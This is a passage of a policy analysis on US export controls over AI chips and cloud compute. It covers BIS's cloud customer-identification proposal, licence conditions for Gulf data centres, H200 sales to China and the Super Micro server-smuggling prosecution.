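The proposal gave American resellers the same duties as other providers, though they could adopt the programme of the company whose services they resold. Foreign resellers were outside BIS's direct control, so the American provider had to make them run their own programmes. The provider had to give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not corrected a failure.

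Once a year, each provider would certify to BIS that it had reviewed and updated its programme. It would also report how many customers it had, which foreign resellers it used, how many foreign accounts it had not verified and when it would close each of those accounts. Customers' identity records would stay with the provider unless the government obtained them by legal process.

A provider could avoid most of these requirements by running an approved programme to deter abuse of its services. The programme would have to identify and respond to warning signs of cyberattacks, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, and senior management would have to oversee it. The commerce secretary would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in an industry group that shared threat data before deciding whether to approve the programme. This approach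 is much better suited to catching hackers, who often behave suspiciously, than to finding Chinese AI companies, because a well-run training job looks the same whoever owns the company.

The secretary could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner, or for a whole country, on evidence of malicious cyber activity. These "special measures" would last up to a year unless renewed. The introduction to BIS's proposal says they could start 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation gives providers at least 180 days. Apart from these measures, nothing in the plan would have stopped a provider from renting any number of chips to ByteDance once it had verified the company's identity.

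Violations carried the penalties in IEEPA. The maximum civil fine was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violators faced up to 20 years in prison.

### Reports on large training runs

A provider would have had 15 days to notify BIS once it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Having an approved programme to deter abuse would not have exempted the provider from this duty. The report would have had to identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of operations in the training run and give the run's start and end dates. It would also have had to describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft.

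The duty also applied to indirect arrangements. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. If the American company has reason to believe the credits will go towards training such a model, it must report the deal.

BIS left the size of a reportable model to later rules. Until BIS set one, the default in Biden's order applied, which was more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s. Section 744.24 applies from about 760 H100s. Under the default, a Chinese company could have rented 5,000 H100s for a year without its provider having to report a training run, although the provider would still have had to identify the company.

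### Cost and objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year on an annualised basis. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS). It counted 25 providers for the low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, though it acknowledged that most of those resellers probably do not resell cloud services.

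The low estimate works out at about $10,800 per provider, which looks too small for an industry dominated by four very large companies. BIS assumed that an employee would take 20 minutes to check a customer and record the result. At that rate, a provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would need about 17 full-time staff for these checks. Automation would reduce the staff needed, and many providers already collect much of the information. However, neither estimate includes foreign resellers' costs or sales lost to competitors abroad.

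Companies worried most about lost sales. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, commenters warned that honest AI developers would move to non-American providers to avoid the checks. Some said their existing security measures were enough. Others wanted BIS to drop the disclosure duties or apply the rule to fewer products and companies. Commenters on an earlier draft plan in 2021 had doubted that identity checks would work against skilled hackers.

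The warning about lost customers was reasonable in 2024, when a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a Singaporean provider that asked for less information. It is weaker now for large clusters, because § 744.24 applies to data centres outside the United States regardless of who owns them. It still holds for ordinary servers, since a customer who wants to avoid US identity checks can rent one in Germany in a few minutes.

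In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity checks an important step despite their limits. But they urged BIS to delay requiring reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules.

The burden on small providers depends on what the checks are for. A hacker can launch an attack from a server that costs a few dollars a month, so BIS included free trials and refused to exempt small companies. It also covered services such as proxies and content delivery networks, which have little to do with AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a rule meant only to identify customers on that scale could exempt anyone renting fewer than, say, 100 advanced chips. Most small providers would then never have to check a customer.

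### What became of the plan

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow. The proposal was still on BIS's list of planned rules that December, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The proposal was still not final in March 2025, when AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected its copy for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

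The rule then disappeared from summaries of the government's plans. The highlights in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) do not include it. They do include a rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but that is a separate proposal about risks in the technology supply chain. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of Commerce's 2026 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the identity rule as planned, completed or withdrawn. That summary covers only rules affecting trade, so the omission does not prove that Commerce withdrew the rule. Commerce has most likely let the plan lapse without formally ending it.

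In January 2025 Biden cited the 2021 order as part of the legal framework for the cyberattack emergency, in a message to Congress printed as *House Document 119-13*. Trump, who signed the order, does not appear to have revoked it. Commerce could therefore revive the identity checks without new authority, but would probably need a new order for the training reports.

### From frontier AI to Chinese tenants

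Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had made a broader case for KYC in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that KYC would let the government see who was developing the most powerful models and would close gaps in export controls. They also pointed out that a provider can cap a customer's compute or cut it off. To limit the scheme to the largest users, they wanted a threshold that would rise or fall as the technology changed.

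*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) developed the idea, proposing that cloud companies secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, where necessary, enforce the rules by cutting customers off.

Work from 2026 focuses more on Chinese companies renting American chips. King could only estimate the scale of that rental. Identity records would have let the government measure it for US providers, though the government would still have had to request the records from the providers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act want to go further and let BIS require a licence for the rental itself. Any such licence would need the customer checks that the 2024 plan tried to standardise.

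BIS has meanwhile introduced customer checks in parts of the chip trade. In January 2025 it created a know-your-customer form for companies that manufacture and package advanced chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. BIS also makes customer checks a condition of some chip licences and expects data centres to carry out due diligence under § 744.24.

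### How far the bank model fits

BIS borrowed heavily from banking rules. American banks must also form a reasonable belief about who a customer is, using documents or other means, and a Treasury rule issued in 2016 made them identify people who own 25% or more of a corporate customer. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposed rule from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, would extend this model to companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency.

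In one respect, KYC should be easier for large cloud rentals than for banking. A big bank has tens of millions of customers, while probably no more than a few hundred companies in the world rent thousands of advanced chips at once. A provider could spend weeks investigating each of them. Contracts of that size already involve lawyers, credit checks and engineers who need to know what the customer is planning.

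Banks have other advantages over cloud providers. Money usually passes through several banks, so a second may catch what the first missed. Nearly all countries have committed to common standards against money laundering, and examiners check whether banks follow the rules. A cloud customer can deal with a single provider in a country that doesn't require providers to identify their customers. A court can freeze stolen money, but closing a cloud account does not recover a trained model the customer has already downloaded.

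Even with these advantages, banks regularly fail to stop criminals from moving money through shell companies. KYC works best against customers who are careless or have a reputation to protect. Alibaba, for example, is unlikely to forge its ownership papers to rent US servers, but a shell company set up only to hide its owner might.

### A Singapore customer with a Chinese parent

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks an American provider for 1,000 H100s in Virginia. A listed AI company headquartered in Hangzhou owns it through a holding company in the Cayman Islands and, below that, another in the British Virgin Islands. The AI company's founder is its chairman and holds 20% of the shares, and no other shareholder has more than 10%. The Singapore company has a local director and pays from a local bank account.

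| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company register | The director and the British Virgin Islands shareholder | Everyone further up the chain |
| Payment details | The Singapore bank account | Where the money came from before that |
| IP addresses | Logins from Hangzhou, if engineers connect directly | Their location, if they connect through the Singapore office |
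| Beneficial owners under the 2024 plan | The founder, if his role counts as substantial control | The Hangzhou company, because only individuals count |
| Search of the Entity List | Any company in the chain that BIS has named | Subsidiaries that BIS has not named |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | The Chinese parent, if the provider has the full chain | The parent, if a nominee conceals it |

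Every document the provider receives could be genuine. Singapore requires most companies to keep a register of who controls them, but only government agencies can see it, so the provider would have to ask the customer for the rest of the ownership chain.

The 2024 plan would not necessarily have made the provider ask who the customer's ultimate parent is, which is the most useful question for export controls because the headquarters test depends on the answer. BIS wanted the names of individuals, because an individual hacker can be investigated and charged. The founder's 20% stake is below the ownership threshold, so if the provider decided that only the Singaporean director exercised substantial control, its file would contain one Singaporean name and no mention of Hangzhou.

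A Delaware subsidiary could have avoided even this. A company organised under American law is a US person, wherever its owners are. If no individual held 25% of the company and an American manager controlled it, the provider could have concluded that the rule did not apply to the account.

The obvious fix is to require every large customer to name its ultimate parent and that parent's headquarters, and to provide a chart of the companies in between. An honest customer could do this in an afternoon. A customer that wanted to hide its parent could put a nominee at the top of the chart, but it would then have to tell the same lie to its bank, its auditor and anyone else who asked for the chart.

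### The 50% affiliates rule

The Entity List has the same problem with subsidiaries. BIS lists companies by name, and until 2025 the restrictions generally did not cover a listed company's separately organised subsidiaries unless BIS named them too. The affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company that one or more listed companies own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It also covered companies on certain other US lists. BIS designed the test to match the one the Treasury has long used for financial sanctions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through a New 50 Percent Rule*.

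The Treasury's method applies the restriction down the ownership chain one company at a time. If a listed company owns 50% of a second company, and the second owns 50% of a third, the third is restricted too, even though the listed company's economic share of it is only 25%. The method also adds stakes together, so a company is restricted if two listed companies each own 25% of it.

In the Singapore example, the affiliates rule would restrict every company in the chain if BIS had listed the Hangzhou parent. If it had not, the rule would make no difference, because being Chinese does not put a company on the Entity List. The headquarters test covers both cases, but only for advanced chips, while the affiliates rule applies to nearly everything subject to US export controls.

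The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Miller & Chevalier connect the suspension with trade talks between the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended it through 10 January 2027. The rule will return automatically after that unless BIS acts again, and Commerce's 2026 agenda includes a final version.

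The return of the affiliates rule would affect Megaspeed, which is now on the Entity List. At present, Megaspeed could set up a subsidiary that is not on the list. Once the rule returns, that subsidiary would face the same restrictions as Megaspeed from its first day, although its suppliers would still have to find out who owned it.

### What usage data shows

A cloud company can learn a lot about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can often use information they mostly already collect for billing and maintenance to tell whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used.

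The amount of compute is the easier part. If a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, the most it can do at 16 bits is:

4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

At a realistic 40% of theoretical speed, the total is about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider can be confident that the customer did not do a 16-bit training run of 10²⁶ operations on these machines alone, whatever software the customer was running.

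A provider can roughly estimate a model's size from the customer's storage use, without reading the training data. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a fault. A full copy often takes about 14 bytes per parameter, because it includes the training software's working values as well as the model. A customer that writes a 1.4-terabyte file every few hours may well be training a model with about 100 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, 8 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train that model on about 13 trillion tokens.

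These estimates can be wrong by a wide margin. Some developers save smaller files, and many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Training also increasingly has a model generate many answers and learn from the best ones, which looks much like serving users. A customer could also mislead the provider by varying the load, padding its files or dividing the work between several accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, discusses stronger methods, including security features in chips and monitoring devices attached to them, but cautions that many of these do not yet exist or have not been thoroughly tested.

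Usage data also cannot show who the customer is, because a training run for a Hangzhou company looks like one for a Singapore bank. The data is most useful for choosing which customers to investigate, such as a supposed online shop that keeps 4,000 chips fully occupied all night.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Names, telephone numbers and IP addresses can be personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A provider with European customers needs one legal basis for collecting this data and another for sending it to the United States, and a duty under US law does not automatically provide either. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its plan was compatible with such laws because the data was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but it did not discuss the exemptions in detail.

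Keeping the records with the provider would have limited the conflict. BIS would also have required providers to protect the records, for example by encryption, and to limit access to employees who needed it. Reports on AI training were a harder problem because they would have sent customers' names, payment details and IP addresses directly to the US government.

The reports would also have exposed trade secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers and also develop AI models. A French AI company using one of these clouds would have had to tell a competitor how large its next model was, when training would finish, and about any theft of its models in the previous four years. The provider could have kept the reports away from its own AI researchers, but BIS did not specifically require that. Letting customers send the sensitive parts straight to the government would have solved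 much of the problem.

### Similar duties in India and China

India has had a comparable rule since 2022. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) providers to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact details, and keep them for at least five years. Providers must also record each customer's "ownership pattern" and reason for hiring the service. The Indian order therefore comes closer than the American plan to requiring providers to identify who owns a company, but it has no test based on where the parent company is headquartered.

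Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India but kept serving Indian users from abroad. American cloud companies feared that their own customers would leave in a similar way. An AI cluster is far harder to move than a VPN server, so a country with many advanced chips could impose checks with less risk of losing the chips.

China requires internet companies to verify users' real identities for many services, and its cloud providers routinely ask for identity documents or business registration papers. Alibaba and Tencent, which both run large clouds, therefore check their customers' identities in China. No American law requires the companies that rent chips to them to do the same.

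## Security conditions on data centres in the Gulf and on chip sales to China

A foreign cloud company needs US permission to get advanced chips, and BIS can require the company to check its customers as a condition of that permission. The US government can do this even though it has no general power to inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi or tell the owner whom to serve. A company that breaks the conditions violates the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and may get no more chips.

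The United States has used this approach with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and, since January 2026, for chip sales to China itself.

### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2024 BIS extended its validated end-user (VEU) programme, which until then had covered only China and India, to data centres in other countries. Exporters could send an approved data centre advanced chips and other necessary equipment without a licence for each shipment. The programme was open to countries where these chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

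An applicant had to give BIS a great deal of information, including:

- its ownership, and any business with governments, armed forces or companies on US blacklists
- its current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented this
- the chips it wanted, why it needed them and how much compute each use required
- its physical security, cybersecurity and rules on which employees could reach the machines
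- its network design and suppliers, with a plan to keep out Chinese-made equipment

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments reviewed the application and also considered whether the host government had given assurances about how the chips would be used. A company with excellent security could therefore still fail if the host government would not cooperate.

Each approval came with conditions written for that particular data centre. BIS's examples included barring anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List, admitting American inspectors, and limiting the computing power that the data centre could provide to countries of concern. Two years later, § 744.24 set a limit of that last kind for data centres everywhere.

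Approved data centres had to report to BIS every six months on the chips they had, when each had arrived, who their customers were and how those customers used the machines. The 2024 plan for American cloud providers, by contrast, would have left most identity records with the provider. Six-monthly reports from Megaspeed would have given BIS an inventory to compare with customs records, but Malaysia was outside the programme because chips sent there did not need a licence.

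The programme seems to have been little used. BIS expected about ten applications, and no data centre is publicly known to have gained the status. Microsoft, for example, has said it sent chips to the Emirates under ordinary licences.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the programme into National and Universal versions and added detailed guidelines. BIS never enforced the rule, but CustomsMobile's copy of the official text, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, shows that the guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026.

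The November 2026 rule probably ended the programme. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, Gayed (2026) writes that BIS removed the data centre framework from § 748.15, and the rule does amend part 748, which contains that section. Some doubt remains because the original programme was three months older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS could have repealed the rule without ending the programme. Gayed also at one point describes the change only as the end of the programme's caps. The safer assumption is that a data centre owner needs an ordinary licence, to which BIS can attach the same conditions.

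### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to either country since late 2023. Both are in Country Group D:4, a list based on concerns about missile technology. Morrison Foerster read the November 2026 rule as restoring the licence requirement for that group. The rule exempts American companies only in the five newly added countries, so Microsoft still needs a licence to send chips to its data centres in Abu Dhabi.

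The first big test was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. American officials worried about its links with Chinese companies, including Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and UAE governments.

That May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the terms included identity checks on customers and a ban on Chinese companies using the technology to train AI models. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. The weakness of using a private contract for part of a regulator's job is that Microsoft would have to bring a case against a business partner in which it had invested $1.5 billion.

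The agreements became much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. The American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The first delivery would be 18,000 GB300s, a faster version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia said several hundred thousand chips could follow over five years.

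Companies still needed export licences after these announcements. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had received licences that September for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to use in its own data centres in the Emirates. Later that month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. It said both approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements.

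Each approval is very large by the standard of § 744.24. Even if a GB300 were only as fast as a B200, 35,000 of them would have a total processing performance (TPP) of:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion

That is 105 times the section's limit of 12 million. The chips would fill about 486 racks of 72 chips each and draw roughly 65 megawatts before cooling, about a third of the 200 megawatts planned for the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus.

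Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Accounts of the Emirati agreement often cite the 500,000 figure, but Washington did not announce it. The 35,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 are about a third of the 100,000 the company would receive each year under the reported plan.

The published conditions are also less detailed than the announcements suggest:

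| Safeguard | What officials have published | What is only reported or remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| American operators | US companies will operate data centres at the Abu Dhabi campus | Whether this applies to the 35,000 chips approved for G42 |
| Customer screening | The two governments will regulate access to the campus, reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved providers | How a provider gets approval; the identity checks in Microsoft's contract, which Smith described |
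| Remote access | § 744.24 requires a licence above 12 million TPP for Chinese companies | Any stricter limit in the licences; the ban on Chinese training that Smith described |
| Physical security | The G42 and Humain approvals depend on security requirements | The standards, and who inspects the sites |

Less is public about the Saudi conditions than the Emirati ones. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) generally keeps licences confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Humain has to admit inspectors or how often it reports. The 2024 programme at least shows what BIS considered reasonable to require of a data centre in a friendly country.

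Having an American company operate the data centre is probably the most useful of these safeguards. A company that runs the cloud service sees every day which accounts use the machines, whereas an inspector may visit only twice a year. An American company's managers also face prosecution in the United States if they knowingly break the rules. But operators earn money from the tenants they are supposed to screen, and a company that manages the building but not the cloud service may see only racks and electricity meters.

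### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. BIS set out the terms the next month, in the rule that introduced case-by-case review.

The rule's limits on speed and memory bandwidth closely fit two chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit of 21,000. Both chips were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, as it also required.

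The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to provide evidence or certify that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them
- exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States
- the chips are not for military or weapons use, and no military or blacklisted user will have remote access
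- the buyer has procedures to check its customers, and has described its physical security
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment before it leaves the United States

The volume limit depends on how many H200s American customers have received in total since launch. If they had received a million, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China. That would be more, in the H100-equivalents used earlier, than all the legal imports ChinaTalk counted up to the end of 2025. AMD would have a separate limit for its own chip. The H200 limit will stop growing as American customers move to newer products, but it will not shrink.

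The laboratory checks that the chips are no faster than the exporter has stated. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale, and it may test a sample from each batch. Testing should stop a manufacturer from sending a better chip under an old name, but it does not show who uses the chip after it arrives.

Testing also helps the US government collect its share. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but the case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s bound for China have to enter the United States first. A day before the rule took effect, Trump announced a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for many domestic uses. Because the tariff applies to H200s bound for China, the government can collect its share without taxing exports, which the US Constitution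 forbids.

### Cloud customers and trained models

The conditions on remote access are harder to apply. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter has to give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other countries, and of users elsewhere whose parent companies are based in one of those eight. This is easy for a buyer with three large tenants, but Alibaba's cloud serves a huge number of companies, many of which sign up online and change how much they rent from day to day. Alibaba could comply by reserving the H200s for a few named customers, but would find it difficult if it added them to its ordinary cloud.

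A cloud company must also promise not to transfer models trained on the chips to users whom the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the promise would stop a cloud company from publishing a model it trained on H200s without BIS's permission, though BIS may have meant only to control which cloud customers receive models.

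Checking either promise would be difficult. BIS says it will verify the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not require the Chinese buyer to admit American inspectors or file regular reports. The 2024 programme required data centres in friendlier countries to do both. BIS could add these conditions to an individual licence, but US officials need the Chinese commerce ministry's agreement to inspect a site in China, and they have sometimes waited a long time for it.

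### Beijing's control over imports

BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year. Chinese officials were as much of an obstacle as the American conditions. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had told agents H200s could not enter the country, but later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for large technology companies.

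Nvidia told investors in February that Washington had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In March, Jensen Huang said that orders had arrived and Nvidia was restarting production. Because the licences are confidential, it is hard to establish how many H200s Chinese companies have received since then.

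China's hesitation makes sense as industrial policy, because every H200 that Alibaba buys might displace a sale by Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker. But Chinese AI companies want the chips, which are more capable than most domestic alternatives. Beijing can manage this conflict by deciding which companies may import H200s and how many. BIS can limit H200 sales through its conditions, but it cannot make China accept them.

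### Selling some chips while restricting rentals

It seems contradictory to sell H200s to Alibaba in China while restricting its access to chips in Malaysia. If the danger is that Chinese companies will train powerful models, chips in Hangzhou should be more worrying, because Americans cannot switch them off.

The legal rules are less contradictory than this suggests:

| Chip | Buying it for use in China | Renting it abroad, above the limit |
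|---|---|---|
| H200 | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions | Case-by-case review |
| B200 | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its rule brings remote access into line with controls on shipments. BIS treats renting an H200 much like buying one, but it is more lenient about renting a B200 than buying one.

Supporters of this policy distinguish between older and newer chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule by saying that America's "most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China. The H200 is not among the most advanced, since Nvidia has replaced it with the Blackwell generation. The administration also wants Chinese developers to keep using American technology, and selling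 them an older chip can help achieve this while the best chips stay under tighter control.

Opponents of the sales reply that a company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. By TPP, about 2.3 H200s match one B200, so 500,000 H200s would have the raw speed of roughly 220,000 B200s. The older chips would use about 60% more electricity for the same work and need more networking, but China has plenty of electricity. The H200's large memory also makes it good at running models for users.

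Opponents of the rental limits would rather have Chinese companies rent chips than own them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer's access. That advantage depends on who runs the cloud.

The distinction between chip generations is a reasonable basis for policy only if the total number of older chips stays limited. The 50% cap would allow enough H200s to increase China's compute substantially, so the effect depends largely on how many licences BIS grants. The presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own H200s in Malaysia is harder to defend, because the chips would be easier to inspect there than in China.

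### How well licence conditions work

A licence can be far more precise than a general ban. For example, BIS can approve 5,000 chips for one building in Riyadh, name the tenants and require a report every six months. If a new risk appears, BIS can set different terms for the next shipment without changing the rules for other countries.

BIS can also withdraw permission quickly. In September 2025, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended the validated end-user status of Samsung and SK Hynix chip factories in China and of a former Intel plant in Dalian. The companies had relied on that status to import American equipment without individual licences. They had until the end of the year to adjust, and press reports said Washington then gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences. These kept the factories supplied but let BIS reconsider them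 each year.

Revoking permission does not bring back equipment that has already arrived. Suppose Humain received all 35,000 chips at once and then rented 5,000 of them to a Chinese company without permission. BIS could refuse it more chips and try to fine it, but the original 35,000 would go on working. If BIS instead released the chips in seven lots of 5,000, with an inspection before each, Humain would risk losing the remaining chips until the last delivery. After that, it would still want the next generation of chips, but the threat of being refused them would be less immediate.

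Those inspections need the host government's consent, which the Emirates has a strong reason to give because it wants many more chips. But G42's chairman is a senior member of that government, so the officials who give Washington assurances about the company have a direct interest in it. This may make cooperation easier, but it is also a good reason for American officials or independent auditors to check the machines themselves. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers abroad to cover every kind of controlled product, so it could not check many large data centres thoroughly without more staff.

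The hardest part of enforcing these conditions may be refusing the next shipment. The United Arab Emirates has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia has promised up to $1 trillion. An official who found a serious violation in Abu Dhabi would have to recommend action that could endanger those investments, Nvidia's sales and a diplomatic relationship. Host governments know this and may reasonably expect Washington to overlook small violations.

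BIS could make enforcement more credible by deciding the penalties in advance. A licence might state that if more than 1% of the chips were unaccounted for, deliveries would stop until an audit was complete, without a new political decision. Publishing that term, but not the customers' names or the site's security plans, would let Congress see whether BIS applied it.

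## The Super Micro prosecution: servers sent on through Southeast Asia

Licence conditions bind only buyers who need a licence, and until November 2026 most companies in Southeast Asia could buy advanced chips without one. American prosecutors say smugglers used one such company to send servers containing Nvidia chips on to China. The servers came from Super Micro Computer, a Californian server manufacturer. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board.

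### The charges

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran Super Micro's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. All three faced one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which carries up to 20 years in prison. They also faced one count of conspiring to smuggle goods and one of conspiring to defraud the United States, each carrying up to five years.

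The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Brokers found customers in China, and Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in plain boxes and send them to China. The group produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff.

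Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At the roughly $34,000 per GPU that Megaspeed's import records imply, that would be about 73,500 GPUs, or 9,200 servers with eight chips each. The announcement says that at least $510 million worth of servers sold between late April and mid-May 2025 went to China, but it does not give the total that reached China.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original counts and to conspiring to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reported that the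 court had moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. EconoTimes' more recent *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) says Liaw is due in court on 3 May.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the defendants had deceived the company. Super Micro has cut ties with them, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. The company had broken export rules before, and pleaded guilty in 2006 over computer parts that ended up in Iran (Fortune, 2026).

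On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive who is also a fugitive. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the diversion as partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes the US attorney as saying that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant and says its business is lawful. But prosecutors now allege in court that servers bought for it went to China, an allegation absent from earlier official statements about the company.

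### A Bangkok company and Alibaba

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. The May 2026 Bloomberg article *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (Hawkins and Lindberg) identified it as OBON Corp of Bangkok, citing people familiar with the matter. The same people said that Alibaba was one of several end customers in China.

OBON helped create Siam AI, the company at the centre of Thailand's plans for a national AI cloud. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, ran OBON until at least May 2024. He told Bloomberg that he had left OBON when he started Siam AI, that he could not comment on the suspicions about OBON, and that Siam AI was "not involved in this". Bloomberg could not reach OBON, and a Thai government spokesperson declined to comment.

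Alibaba denied any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and any involvement in smuggling. Its spokesperson did not directly answer when asked whether the company had ever used banned Nvidia chips in China. Super Micro would not discuss its relationship with OBON.

The evidence about OBON is stronger than the evidence about Alibaba. Import records show that OBON's purchases fell steeply when Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024, and surged in April and May 2025, when prosecutors say the largest known batch went to China. No similar public record connects the servers to Alibaba, so that claim relies on anonymous sources.

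### Chances to stop the servers

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 well before the largest known diversion. Hawkins and Lindberg's account of the indictment, together with the Justice Department's, gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | Company-1 brings Super Micro nearly $100 million in revenue in one quarter |
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments |
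| April 2025 | Super Micro pauses shipments again, but soon lifts the hold |
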